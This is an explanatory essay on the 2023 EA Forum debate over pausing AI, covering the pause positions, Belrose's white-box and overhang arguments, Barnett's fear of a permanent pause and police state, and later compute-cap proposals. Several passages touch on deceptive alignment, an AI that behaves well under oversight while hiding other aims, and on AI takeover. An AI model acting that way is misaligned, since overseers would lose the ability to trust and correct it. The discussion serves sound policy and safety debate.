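# The case that AI pause advocacy could backfire, as critics made it in the 2023 EA Forum debate

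## What the 2023 debate asked and what its writers meant by a pause

An AI pause is a government-enforced halt to training AI models above some level of computing power or capability. Its supporters fear that companies will build systems more capable than people before anyone has solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what their developers or users intend. Since 2023, campaigners have pressed for a pause through open letters, protests and lobbying. Some critics share at least part of this fear but argue that a pause, or even the campaign for one, would make AI more dangerous. Several of them made this argument in a September 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the main online discussion board of a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

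The debate followed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs did not act quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The institute also wanted new regulators for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, an auditing system and liability for harm. More than 31,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. By September the letter had drawn a great deal of attention to the idea of slowing AI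 but had not led to a pause.

Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism then invited eleven people to debate whether to push for a pause. The format loosely followed Cato Unbound, an online magazine that publishes essays and replies on a single question. The debate opened with three posts on 16 September, and more followed over the next nine days. Contributors wrote as individuals, not for their employers. The index of the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* lists nine of the eleven as authors.

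| Date in 2023 | Writer | Affiliation at the time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 September | David Manheim | ALTER, a research nonprofit | For an international ban on large models that no review body has cleared |
| 16 September | Nora Belrose | EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group | Against a pause |
| 16 September | Thomas Larsen | Center for AI Policy | For rules to monitor AI development and slow it |
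| 17 September | Zach Stein-Perlman | AI Impacts, a research group | For slowing AI in some ways and not others |
| 18 September | Rob Bensinger | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | For a total stop |
| 19 September | Matthew Barnett | Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI | Against an indefinite pause |
| 20 September | Holly Elmore | Independent pause advocate | For taking the case for a pause to the public |
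| 21 September | Quintin Pope | Oregon State University | Against rules that concentrate power over AI |
| 25 September | Anonymous researcher | A major AI lab | For a conditional pause, against public pressure |

### Five positions

The blogger Scott Alexander, who had agreed to sum up the debate, did so on 10 October in *Pause For Thought* (2023). He wrote that most participants "posted their manifesto and went home", and that the real exchanges took place in the comments under Belrose's post. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible, and whether it would help.

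The writers did mostly agree on how a pause would work. Governments would ban "frontier" models, for instance those trained with more computing power than GPT-4, and leave smaller ones alone or regulate them more lightly. They would police their own companies by tracking high-performance chips. Countries that stayed out would face a ban on chip exports and the usual diplomatic pressure. Beyond these shared points, Alexander sorted the proposals into five types.

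In a *simple pause*, the demand that made the letter famous, labs stop for six months or a bit longer and then carry on. The organizers could not find anyone to defend it, although many of the participants had signed the letter. Alexander describes the letter as a compromise that people signed to show support for whichever stronger position they held. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might change nothing. It might also make things worse.

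One worry about a pause is the *hardware overhang*, also called compute overhang. AI improves because researchers find better algorithms and because chips get faster and cheaper. A ban on large training runs slows the work on algorithms slightly, since researchers have fewer big models to test ideas on, but chip makers carry on as before. When the ban ends, every company can use the accumulated hardware at once, and progress that would have come in steps comes in a jump. Gradual progress lets developers find the faults in one system before they build the next. A large enough jump is a *fast takeoff*, a sudden rise in capability that leaves little time to find and correct faults. Six months of chip progress would make a small jump, but the worry grows with the length of the pause.

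The other reason is the race between developers. If America pauses and China does not, China catches up. Within a country, the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey, and they lose ground to the rest. But a pause would also give alignment research more time. Alexander accepted this as a real benefit, but thought a six-month halt starting on an arbitrary date would mostly waste it.

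This category leaves out some of what the letter proposed. The Future of Life Institute had asked for regulators and audits alongside the halt, though readers remembered the six months. Part of what Alexander treats as a separate and better idea was therefore in the original text.

A *surgical pause* is a short halt, timed carefully. Alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so the best time to stop is just before AI becomes dangerous. The right length depends on how far ahead the pausing side is. Alexander estimated that if the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the West should pause for slightly less than two years. A leading lab could also do this alone by using its lead to work on safety. He noted that OpenAI and, in its earlier days, DeepMind had promised something similar, "with varying levels of believability".

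Much of the reasoning came from Stein-Perlman, whose *How to think about slowing AI* (2023) argues that time matters more when critical systems are close but nobody has deployed them yet. The post calls this period "crunch time". An early pause can make things worse by this measure, because if developers catch up afterwards, powerful AI arrives later but crunch time is shorter.

The anonymous lab researcher's proposal, which Alexander includes in this category, was a *conditional pause*, which starts only when tests show that a model has reached a set level of danger. The researcher's example was a model that could do 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself without human help, with 80% reliability. Its developer would then have to stop until it could show that the associated risks would not arise. An *unconditional pause* starts now, whatever the tests show. If the tests are good,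 the condition partly answers the obvious objection to surgical timing, that nobody may know when dangerous AI is near. It doesn't reduce uncertainty about the size of the lead. Stein-Perlman added by email that the United States might see China catching up and end a pause early, and labs would then exploit the overhang after all.

Manheim and Larsen defended a *regulatory pause*, in which development stops until a regulator exists and can decide what may proceed. Alexander compared the regulator to the US Food and Drug Administration, with a fast track for small models and close scrutiny of frontier ones. He argued that American regulators have made nuclear power safe largely by preventing new plants, and medicines safe through long delays that have led to many deaths. Such regulation reliably stops bad things but also stops many good ones, which is a bad tradeoff if the danger is spam but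 perhaps a good one if the danger is extinction.

Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) proposes sorting future models into unacceptable, high-risk and low-risk, and banning, reviewing or permitting them accordingly. Countries would immediately start monitoring models larger than GPT-3 and enforcing existing laws that AI misuse breaks. They would also pass laws that, from 2025, banned training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body with the power to refuse had reviewed it. The ban on each dangerous type would have no end date, but safety experts could relax it as they became satisfied. Existing systems would stay in use. Manheim thought nobody could monitor or enforce a halt that started immediately and ended on schedule, and that a halt by one country would favor "the least responsible actors".

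People who favor a *total stop* doubt that a regulator could tell a safe system from one that only looks safe. They fear *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI behaves well while people have power over it but secretly has other aims. Review is no protection if that can happen, or if a system is dangerous even inside the laboratory that tests it. Bensinger defended this position, and Alexander thought it also lay behind Elmore's case for public advocacy. Alexander did not think such a stop could last forever, because algorithms and chips keep improving and at some point an ordinary laptop will be enough to train a dangerous model. The state would then have to restrict ever weaker machines or give up. When he entered drastic restrictions on computing power into an online forecasting tool, its predicted date for transformative AI moved from 2040 to 2070 at the latest.

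The line between a regulatory pause and a total stop is blurry. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with Manheim "at a high level", and both wanted a multilateral agreement. Elmore objected by email that Alexander had taken the distinction between a mere pause and a regulatory pause from the opponents. Campaigners like her mostly wanted a long pause, during which alignment research might succeed, governments might set effective rules, or at the very least people would not die if alignment proved impossible.

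The remaining position is *no pause*. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) defends it on the grounds that a halt would weaken safety research and end in a sudden jump. Barnett and Pope fit the scheme less well. Alexander separately discusses Barnett's warning that a pause could become permanent and Pope's warning that AI, and some ways of regulating it, could concentrate power. Both were open to some regulation.

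### Manheim's complaint

Manheim thought the two sides had argued past each other. Alexander quotes him as saying that "many opponents were opposed to something different than what supporters were interested in suggesting". Manheim had been blunter in the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, where he called Belrose's target a "giant straw man". Belrose had assumed that a pause would be a temporary measure in some countries, whereas Manheim had proposed a stopgap on the way to international regulation. Manheim also said that Belrose had had access to his essay and one other for a week before posting.

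Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap does not mean a global agreement will follow. If none does, the world is left with a partial pause, and whether that is worse than no pause was, in Belrose's words, "a big part of what we're debating".

I think Manheim is right about the proposals and Belrose is right about the question.

None of the nine posts asked for a short halt in a few countries, so the pause Belrose criticized was not the one supporters wanted. But Belrose was predicting what governments would do in response to the demand, and defining the demand better does not refute that prediction. Manheim later partly conceded the point, writing that Barnett had persuaded him that a naive pause for a fixed period was more plausible than he had thought.

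The complaint came up again in Alexander's later satirical dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which a supporter keeps proposing a treaty with China while an opponent keeps denouncing a unilateral American halt. Alexander backs the supporter with quotations, including one from the campaign group PauseAI, which asks for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign. The quotations are good evidence of what campaigners want but no evidence of what a legislature would pass in response.

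### Three claims in the word "backfire"

West had asked whether to *push* for a pause, and there are at least three separate reasons to answer no.

Some critics argued that a pause would do harm even if governments enacted it in the form its supporters want. Belrose argued that a global moratorium would need a global government and so risk permanent tyranny. Barnett objected to an *indefinite pause*, meaning legal limits that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Pope objected to rules that would leave the most powerful AI with a few large corporations.

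A critic may instead argue that advocating for a good pause will lead to a bad one. Most of Belrose's post made this argument. Belrose expected a halt in some Western countries that left chip development untouched, and Barnett thought a temporary pause might never end. Someone can believe all of this and still think the ideal treaty is an excellent idea. But after repeated misunderstandings, Belrose added a note to the post explaining that the opposition was "disjunctive", meaning that a global pause was unlikely to happen and would be bad if it did.

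The remaining claim is about the campaign for a pause, and it could be true even if no pause follows. The anonymous researcher made it most directly, arguing that public pressure would lead labs to work on looking safe rather than being safe. The researcher wanted a conditional pause and did not object to lobbying labs and policymakers. Stephen Clare, who was not one of the eleven, made a milder argument in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics* (2023), where he preferred calling for regulation to calling for a pause.

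These claims need different evidence. Proof that alignment research would go well under a ban on large training runs would seriously weaken Belrose's case, but it would not be evidence of how a lab's safety team behaves when the public is watching.

### Alexander's verdict

Alexander worried little about tyranny. Global treaties usually fail because countries do not sign them or because they do not work, and he expected public support for a ban to vanish once it threatened people's laptops. He did not think China's likely refusal was a reason to avoid talks, since America could decline to sign unless enough other countries did. He worried more about never getting advanced AI. He guessed that AI had about a 20% chance of destroying the world, but that a world without it had an over 50% chance of disaster or steep decline within a century. This is why short, carefully designed pauses appealed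 to him and a permanent stop did not.

He thought a lot depended on whether alignment researchers needed better models to work on. The few he had asked said GPT-4 was keeping them busy enough. He ended up willing to consider a regulatory or surgical pause. He favored a strong one if its supporters could secure cooperation between countries, and otherwise a weaker one designed not to put America behind hostile states. He did not entirely trust the government to get it right, but he wanted to see its proposal before rejecting it.

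## Nora Belrose: a pause would weaken safety research and end in a sudden jump

Alexander left open whether alignment researchers need stronger models to work on. Belrose thinks they do, because nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt. Software has bugs and cars have design flaws, which engineers find by watching what goes wrong. Alignment researchers likewise have to see how a model behaves, choose a correction and apply it in time. Under a ban on anything stronger than GPT-4, they could do this only with models that Belrose thinks developers can already align pretty well.

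That view of GPT-4 depends on distinguishing alignment from robustness. Users can "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into harmful output, but people can trick a well-meaning human assistant too. Belrose also thinks too much training against jailbreaks could do harm by producing models that treat their users as adversaries.

Belrose draws on history to argue that safety research suffers without strong models. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study and mostly worked on theory. Belrose calls this period the last "pause" and thinks little came of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then the leading center of theoretical work, has said its own efforts failed. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* mostly assumed that programmers would write an AI's values by hand and get them wrong, whereas current models learn values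 from text that people wrote.

Daniel Filan objected in the comments that Bostrom had got some things right and had described something like the direction alignment research later took. After a long argument, Alexander concluded in *Pause For Thought* that Bostrom had made some useful theoretical points and some practical guesses, most of which now seem outdated. Belrose also narrowed the claim in the comments under *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose called the MIRI years a "cautionary tale" and predicted worse research during a pause, but not a return to pure theory.

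Even the narrower claim is hard to support with this history. Researchers in a pause would have GPT-4, unlike those before 2020, who had no capable model. The successes Belrose lists, such as training models on human ratings of their answers, all came from models no stronger than GPT-4, so a ban on stronger models would not have prevented them. The argument is more convincing for failures that first appear in stronger models, since nobody can study those until someone builds such a model.

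### The white box argument

Belrose's optimism about alignment comes mainly from the claim that an AI is a "white box", meaning that its developer can read and change every number in its neural network. A brain is a black box because nobody can observe most of what happens inside it, let alone adjust it, so parents have to rely on example, reward and punishment. Backpropagation computes which small change to each of the network's numbers, called weights, would most improve its score on a measure the developer chose. Gradient descent then makes the change, and the developer repeats the two steps until the score stops improving.

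Belrose infers that a hidden motive would not survive training. A secret plan to kill people would not improve a model's ratings, and gradient descent favors the simplest network that scores well, so training should gradually remove the plan. Belrose compares this to the brain's reward system, which also adjusts neural circuits directly, by simple rules, and reliably gives people empathy for their friends and an instinct to look after their children.

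Rafael Harth, Steven Byrnes and other commenters replied that good behavior may be poor evidence of good goals. Training scores a model's outputs, so a model that gives helpful answers to serve some other aim gets the same score as a sincere one. Belrose answered that internalizing a goal just means continuing to pursue it in new situations. On that definition, the dispute is about generalization, or how a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. Belrose saw no reason to expect the simple functions that networks tend to learn to be deceptive. Alexander judged the question unresolved.

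Belrose wrote in the comments that the easier alignment is, the less a pause can gain and the more its side effects matter. The low value Belrose places on extra research time therefore depends on the white box argument. The predictions about other countries and hardware do not depend on it, so someone who thinks alignment is very hard could still accept them. The white box argument is also slightly at odds with Belrose's fear of a sudden jump. If gradient descent reliably removes bad motives, it should do so even in a model far stronger than the last one. The fear makes more sense if the method is good but needs correcting along the way.

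### Work moves to other countries

The rest of Belrose's case concerns the partial pause she expected governments to adopt. Any country could gain a great deal, economically and militarily, by refusing to sign a treaty or by signing and cheating. Illegal labs in the pausing countries would rent computing power abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety would join foreign labs, often by working remotely. Governments outside the pause would encourage AI investment while they had the chance to get ahead. Safety researchers in the pausing countries might need official approval for any experiment that could also advance capabilities. As other countries caught up, politicians would face pressure to end the pause quickly.

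Much of the argument in the comments was about precedents. Gerald Monroe pointed out that many countries had built nuclear weapons. Manheim replied that arms treaties had worked in some cases and that international cooperation had kept some countries from getting the bomb. He also cited the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. Belrose thought most treaties of this kind fail, while Manheim thought most do some good even when they fall short of their aims.

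The CFC ban is a weak precedent for an AI pause, because industry could replace the gases and no army needed them. Belrose had already dismissed the chemical weapons ban as a precedent, arguing that advanced AI would be far more useful in war. Nuclear weapons are a closer match, and their history could support either view. Manheim later granted, in a passage that *Pause For Thought* quotes, that Monroe had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued from the nuclear case. He still thought countries would be motivated to preserve the status quo.

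Alexander suggested that America negotiate a treaty and sign only if enough other countries do. This answers the displacement argument against diplomacy, except, as he acknowledged, that the talks could create so much momentum that America signs even a treaty rigged against it. The suggestion is a weaker defense of a campaign aimed at a national legislature, which can pass a law without waiting for other countries.

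### Gradual progress and the hardware overhang

Belrose thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from fast takeoff. When progress is gradual, developers can use older, well-tested systems to help align each new one. Belrose expected progress to be gradual by default, partly because capabilities grow with computing power along a power law, so each further investment brings a smaller return. Researchers had also found that abilities which seemed to appear suddenly in language models improved smoothly under better measures.

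Progress has since sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) placed 179 models on a single capability scale and found that the best ones improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI may also be speeding up its own development. The evaluation group METR studied this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot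 check much of the reasoning.

Belrose was comparing a risky pause with steady progress. Without a pause, progress is now accelerating, although a doubling of speed is not a sudden jump.

The jump at the end of a pause would come from hardware. Governments would find chip research hard to stop, because consumers and scientists use the same chips. The 2023 open letter did not call for such a halt, and PauseAI's proposal said only that limits on hardware might be needed eventually. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar buys in graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, a company with the same budget could train with 16 times as much computing power after a ten-year pause, and 256 times as much after twenty years.

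Governments could lift the pause in stages, but Belrose points out that the hardware legally available for training would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that hardware doubles every 30 months and governments lift a ten-year pause over five years. The four doublings held back during the pause would become available in those five years, along with the two that chip makers add in the meantime. That makes six doublings in five years, or one every ten months.

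A model by Ho and colleagues can be used to estimate the size of this jump. It treats a system's capability as *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is training compute, *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. With their average *k* of 0.168, a sixteenfold rise in compute adds 0.168 × ln 16, or about 0.47 units. The best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year, so by this rough estimate, ten years of stored-up hardware would add slightly less than one ordinary year of progress all at once. Twenty years' worth would add about 0.93 units, a little less than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

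That would be an unpleasant surprise, but well short of an AI that suddenly leaves everyone behind. The jump could be larger, though. Estimates by Ho and colleagues imply that training compute has risen four- or fivefold a year, and cheaper chips account for only part of that growth. Most of the rest came from increased spending. If companies keep buying chips during a pause, they will have far more than 16 times the computing power when it ends. They might well do so, since the pause supporter in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* would let them keep running existing models for customers.

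Belrose conceded in the comments that slowing AI in general was more reasonable than a moratorium and would lead to a less acute overhang. Belrose also supported regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to make developers liable for harm linked to runaway AI.

### Better algorithms under a compute limit

Belrose's arithmetic leaves out algorithms, which now appear to matter more than hardware. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year, though estimates range from no fall to fiftyfold. Hardware price-performance improves by only about a third a year. With training compute fixed, models would still gain about 0.3 units a year, compared with the usual 0.55. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a similar view from Jared Kaplan,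 Anthropic's chief science officer. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, which Kaplan attributes to rapid algorithmic progress.

This bears out Belrose's prediction that labs would build powerful models just outside the legal definition of a "frontier" model. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, has said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations may miss some capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic now recommends a threshold ten times lower for large developers. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the figures bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another user replied that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

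A limit on something other than compute can have the same weakness. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses an OpenAI proposal based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would stop at agreed levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. But Radar Digital reports that three Claude Sonnet models with nearly identical loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, and warns that limiting pretraining alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks.

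Researchers disagree about whether algorithms would keep improving if governments capped compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett of the debate) catalogs 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimates that researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. However, he counts only experiments in published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale.

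*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests the opposite. If most efficiency gains come from methods that help only at large scale, limits on compute would make those methods less useful and harder to discover, so algorithmic progress might slow substantially.

If researchers did discover them anyway, the overhang would be worse than Belrose calculated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two models. In the usual one, capability is the quality of the algorithms, *A*, multiplied by training compute, *T*. In the other, an extreme case, better algorithms help only while *T* is larger than *A*, so capability stalls at *T*² if compute stops growing. For example, if *A* and *T* both start at 1 and *A* rises to 16 during a pause while *T* stays at 1, capability reaches 16 in the usual model. In the other it stays at 1, so the pause would seem to work perfectly.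 If *T* then rises to 16 when the pause ends, capability reaches 256 in both models, a sixteenfold jump in the usual one and a 256-fold jump in the other.

The same paper raises a less worrying possibility, that capability would rise gradually during the pause instead of jumping at the end. Researchers may have developed methods for large scales because they expected compute to keep growing, and under a lasting cap they might turn to methods that work at small scales.

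Some recent proposals would limit the compute that companies spend on all research, including experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in this compute explains much of the speed-up that METR attributed to AI. Thomas Larsen, who took part in the 2023 debate, now proposes such a cap with Romeo Dean. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), they suggest that companies move most of the compute they now use to improve capabilities to customers and safety research, and that auditors verify how companies use their chips. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to make more durable rules. If governments didn't, companies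 could switch the chips back to capabilities research as soon as the cap ended.

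## Matthew Barnett and Quintin Pope: a pause could become permanent or concentrate power

Larsen and Dean's one-year cap might end a pause too soon for it to help, but Matthew Barnett worried that a pause might never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose an indefinite pause, meaning one with no fixed end date that delays advanced AI by more than ten years. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all human intellectual work at a running cost below $25 an hour.

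Barnett thought effective altruists would make this outcome more likely if they pushed for a pause in general terms, and that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. He was unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, and said so several times in the comments.

The estimate is a personal judgment with no calculation behind it. Barnett supports it with precedents, some temporary and some lasting. Scientists soon lifted their voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research. But a 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests became a treaty in 1963, and many countries' bans on human cloning may never end.

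### How a short ban could become a long one

Barnett saw three routes to an indefinite pause. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could also keep extending a temporary pause. For example, after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a broader plan to close every nuclear plant. Finally, governments could regulate AI so strictly that the rules amount to a ban. American companies can legally build nuclear plants, but US nuclear capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

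The German case is better evidence that opponents of a technology can use a temporary halt than that halts tend to last longer than planned on their own. Barnett expected AI to have many such opponents, including people afraid of losing their jobs. He also thought an AI pause would be unusually hard to lift. Many people who worry about AI fear deceptive alignment, and Barnett doubted that companies could prove a system was free of it within decades if they were required to. The hardware overhang would give governments another reason to delay ending a pause.

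Manheim replied in the comments that he did want strong restrictions to last, with exceptions for types of AI that experts judged safe. Barnett did not object to permanent rules against dangerous AI if someone knew how to write them, but he thought a "moratorium" ordinarily meant building nothing until it ended. How much they disagree depends on whether anyone can ever show that an advanced system is safe. If nobody can, Manheim's rules are an indefinite pause by Barnett's definition.

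### Why Barnett expected a police state

Barnett argued that a country that broke a global ban could become extremely rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. He compared this with tax havens, which governments have repeatedly failed to get rid of because each haven gains by staying outside any agreement. The gain from advanced AI would be much larger, so he thought a lasting ban would need very strong global coordination and probably a world government. If some countries refused to join, the others might have to go to war with them.

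Falling computing costs would make a pause harder to enforce every year. Barnett suggests that developers could eventually train a human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, based on an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. In 2023 that much computing cost around $1 million. A finished system would also be easy to copy and might run on a home computer.

Barnett considers an international ban that raises the cost of producing hardware by 1,000%, or elevenfold. The price of computing has historically halved every two to three years. An elevenfold rise takes about 3.5 halvings to undo (log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46), so continued hardware progress would cancel it in 7 to 10 years.

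Better algorithms would shorten this a lot. Barnett cites an estimate from computer vision that the compute needed for a given result halves every nine months. With the two rates added together, the cost of training would halve 1.7 to 1.8 times a year and return to its old level in about two years. Using the more recent estimate by Ho and colleagues, that compute needs fall sixfold each year, it would take about 14 months.

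These figures assume that the ban does not change the rate of progress. That assumption is strange for hardware, because chip makers fund research from sales, and a ban that made chips eleven times as expensive would presumably reduce those sales. Barnett's argument is stronger for algorithms. Small groups can improve them and share the results online, so a government would have to police what people normally regard as free speech to stop them.

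Barnett concluded that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called this uncertain. To show what that could involve, he quoted Nick Bostrom's scenario in which everyone wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and officers monitor the feeds. He also feared that the damage would outlast the pause, much as East Germans still vote for socialist politicians more often than West Germans do, decades after reunification.

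Barnett did not accuse pause supporters of wanting any of this. He agreed that a police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he thought the evidence for catastrophe was far too abstract to justify a police state.

Barnett's 10% to 50% estimate is for an indefinite pause, meaning one that delays AI by more than ten years, but he thought a police state would be necessary only after a few decades. Much of that probability may therefore come from pauses that ordinary governments could maintain. Multiplying the whole estimate by the badness of global tyranny will greatly overstate the expected harm.

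### The cost to people alive now

A long pause would delay AI's benefits even if nobody had to enforce it brutally. Barnett thought AI might make people several orders of magnitude richer and speed up cures for aging and disease. The usual EA answer comes from Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom accepts that delay sacrifices a lot, but argues that for a utilitarian even a tiny increase in the chance of eventually settling other galaxies matters more. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of over ten million years.

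Barnett finds four assumptions in this argument and doubts all of them:

- Value grows in proportion to resources, so two galaxies are twice as good as one.
- It would be no great loss if other people painlessly replaced everyone alive today.
- A civilization that starts spreading through space much later will be just as valuable.
- A benefit in the distant future counts as much as one today.

He gives an empirical argument against the third. People who worry about AI often think that human values are fragile and that a small error in an AI's values could ruin the future. If so, thousands of years of cultural and biological change could ruin it too. This is a good objection to a million-year pause but a weak one to a twenty-year pause.

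The second assumption matters more for pauses that a government might impose. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI ended all death on the day it arrived, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 7.5% of the people now alive. Someone who cared only about how many of them survive should still accept the delay if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. If the risk is 20%, as Alexander estimated, the pause would have to remove over a third of it. The assumption that AI would end death immediately strongly favors Barnett's argument, but this rough calculation leaves out the wealth he expected AI to create.

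How much people would give up in a pause also depends on what AI can already do. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a later EA Forum post, compares a pause now to a pause on electricity in 1880, because AI may soon drive nearly all economic growth. A commenter replied that growth would exceed 5% a year even if AI stopped getting smarter in 2027, as companies applied existing systems in areas such as robotics. The post's writer was very skeptical and said that limits on chips would slow robotics too.

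### Would states accept tyranny to keep a ban?

Stein-Perlman replied to Barnett that people and states would almost certainly give up a pause before accepting totalitarian rule. On this view, a pause adds very little to the risk of tyranny, even if only a tyranny could make it last. Alexander seems to have agreed, judging by his remarks about treaties and laptops.

Barnett answered that totalitarianism is not unusual. About 26% of people live in closed autocracies, and Hitler's Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China shaped the last century. He also thought governments tend to expand as economies grow. This shows that totalitarian states are common, but Stein-Perlman was asking whether the world's governments would submit to a single totalitarian state to stop a technology they each wanted.

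The anonymous lab researcher accepted that an endless pause would need a police state if research on hardware and algorithms continued. But governments could ban that research too, which the researcher thought would be much easier than building a police state. Barnett would probably say that a worldwide ban on algorithm research would itself be a police state, or nearly one. The researcher pointed out that people could still make progress through other technologies, such as human augmentation.

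In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander used housing as a precedent, writing that people a hundred years ago would have been surprised to learn that California had effectively banned building houses, and would have thought this impossible without a "hypercompetent police state". Barnett replied by email that the Supreme Court upheld zoning in 1926, when people were already worried about where it would lead. He said they would rightly have called it an intrusive expansion of government. An AI ban would also have to work without exceptions, since banning AI in America achieves little if someone can train it in Switzerland.

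Alexander answered that a law can permit something that would still surprise everyone if it happened. For example, Congress could legally tax the middle class at 99%. He added that governments often come close to banning things just by making them annoying. He did not expect this to hold AI back for decades, but he said "maybe" because of the historical record. He thought it was more likely than a global police state, unless an AI did something so terrible that every government overreacted.

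Barnett is right that a permanent ban would have to cover every country, but a ban meant to gain ten or twenty years could exempt many of them if they lacked the chips and researchers to catch up.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts developed the historical argument in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023). Regulators made new nuclear plants uneconomical in America, which completed almost none of the plants it started between 1978 and 2023, and the rest of society carried on. Someone who learned in 1978 that this would happen to nuclear power might have expected a war or an Orwellian state. Heninger also lists geoengineering, where opposition has prevented even research, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. One of the less encouraging cases is the Soviet Union, which signed a treaty against biological weapons and went on developing them.

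Heninger thinks preventing an invention is much easier than stopping an existing one from spreading. Most new work in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually doesn't move abroad. AI researchers are harder to regulate because they can work remotely, but they depend on a chip supply chain in which several stages have only one or a few leading companies. Heninger also expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere.

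Commenters under *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* pointed out that governments have not managed to stamp out alcohol, illegal drugs or pirated online media, all of which people can produce cheaply and in secret. Training a frontier model is still expensive and hard to hide, like building a power station, but if Barnett's cost figures are right, it will become more like distilling alcohol. Another commenter observed that a nuclear plant takes six to eight years to build, whereas a company can train and sell an AI system within a year, so politicians would find the profits harder to refuse.

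Heninger answered that few policymakers expected AI to add more than about 1% a year to growth. Britain's strategy document, for example, mentioned AI 15 times and "nuclear" 43 times. This reply to Barnett gets weaker as AI improves, because governments that see enormous gains will be more tempted to defect.

Most of Heninger's precedents lasted about 50 years. Barnett accepted that ordinary regulation might delay AI for that long, and thought only something like a 1,000-year pause would need more drastic measures. Heninger doubted that a police state would last 1,000 years either, because each generation has to be persuaded to maintain it. Their views are therefore fairly close on any pause a government might now consider, and Barnett's remaining objection is mostly to the harm delay would cause.

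### Barnett at Mechanize

In 2025 Barnett co-founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, former colleagues at Epoch AI. The company's launch announcement, quoted in *You Better Mechanize*, describes a startup that develops virtual work environments and aims to automate the whole economy. According to Fortune, Holly Elmore, by then head of PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

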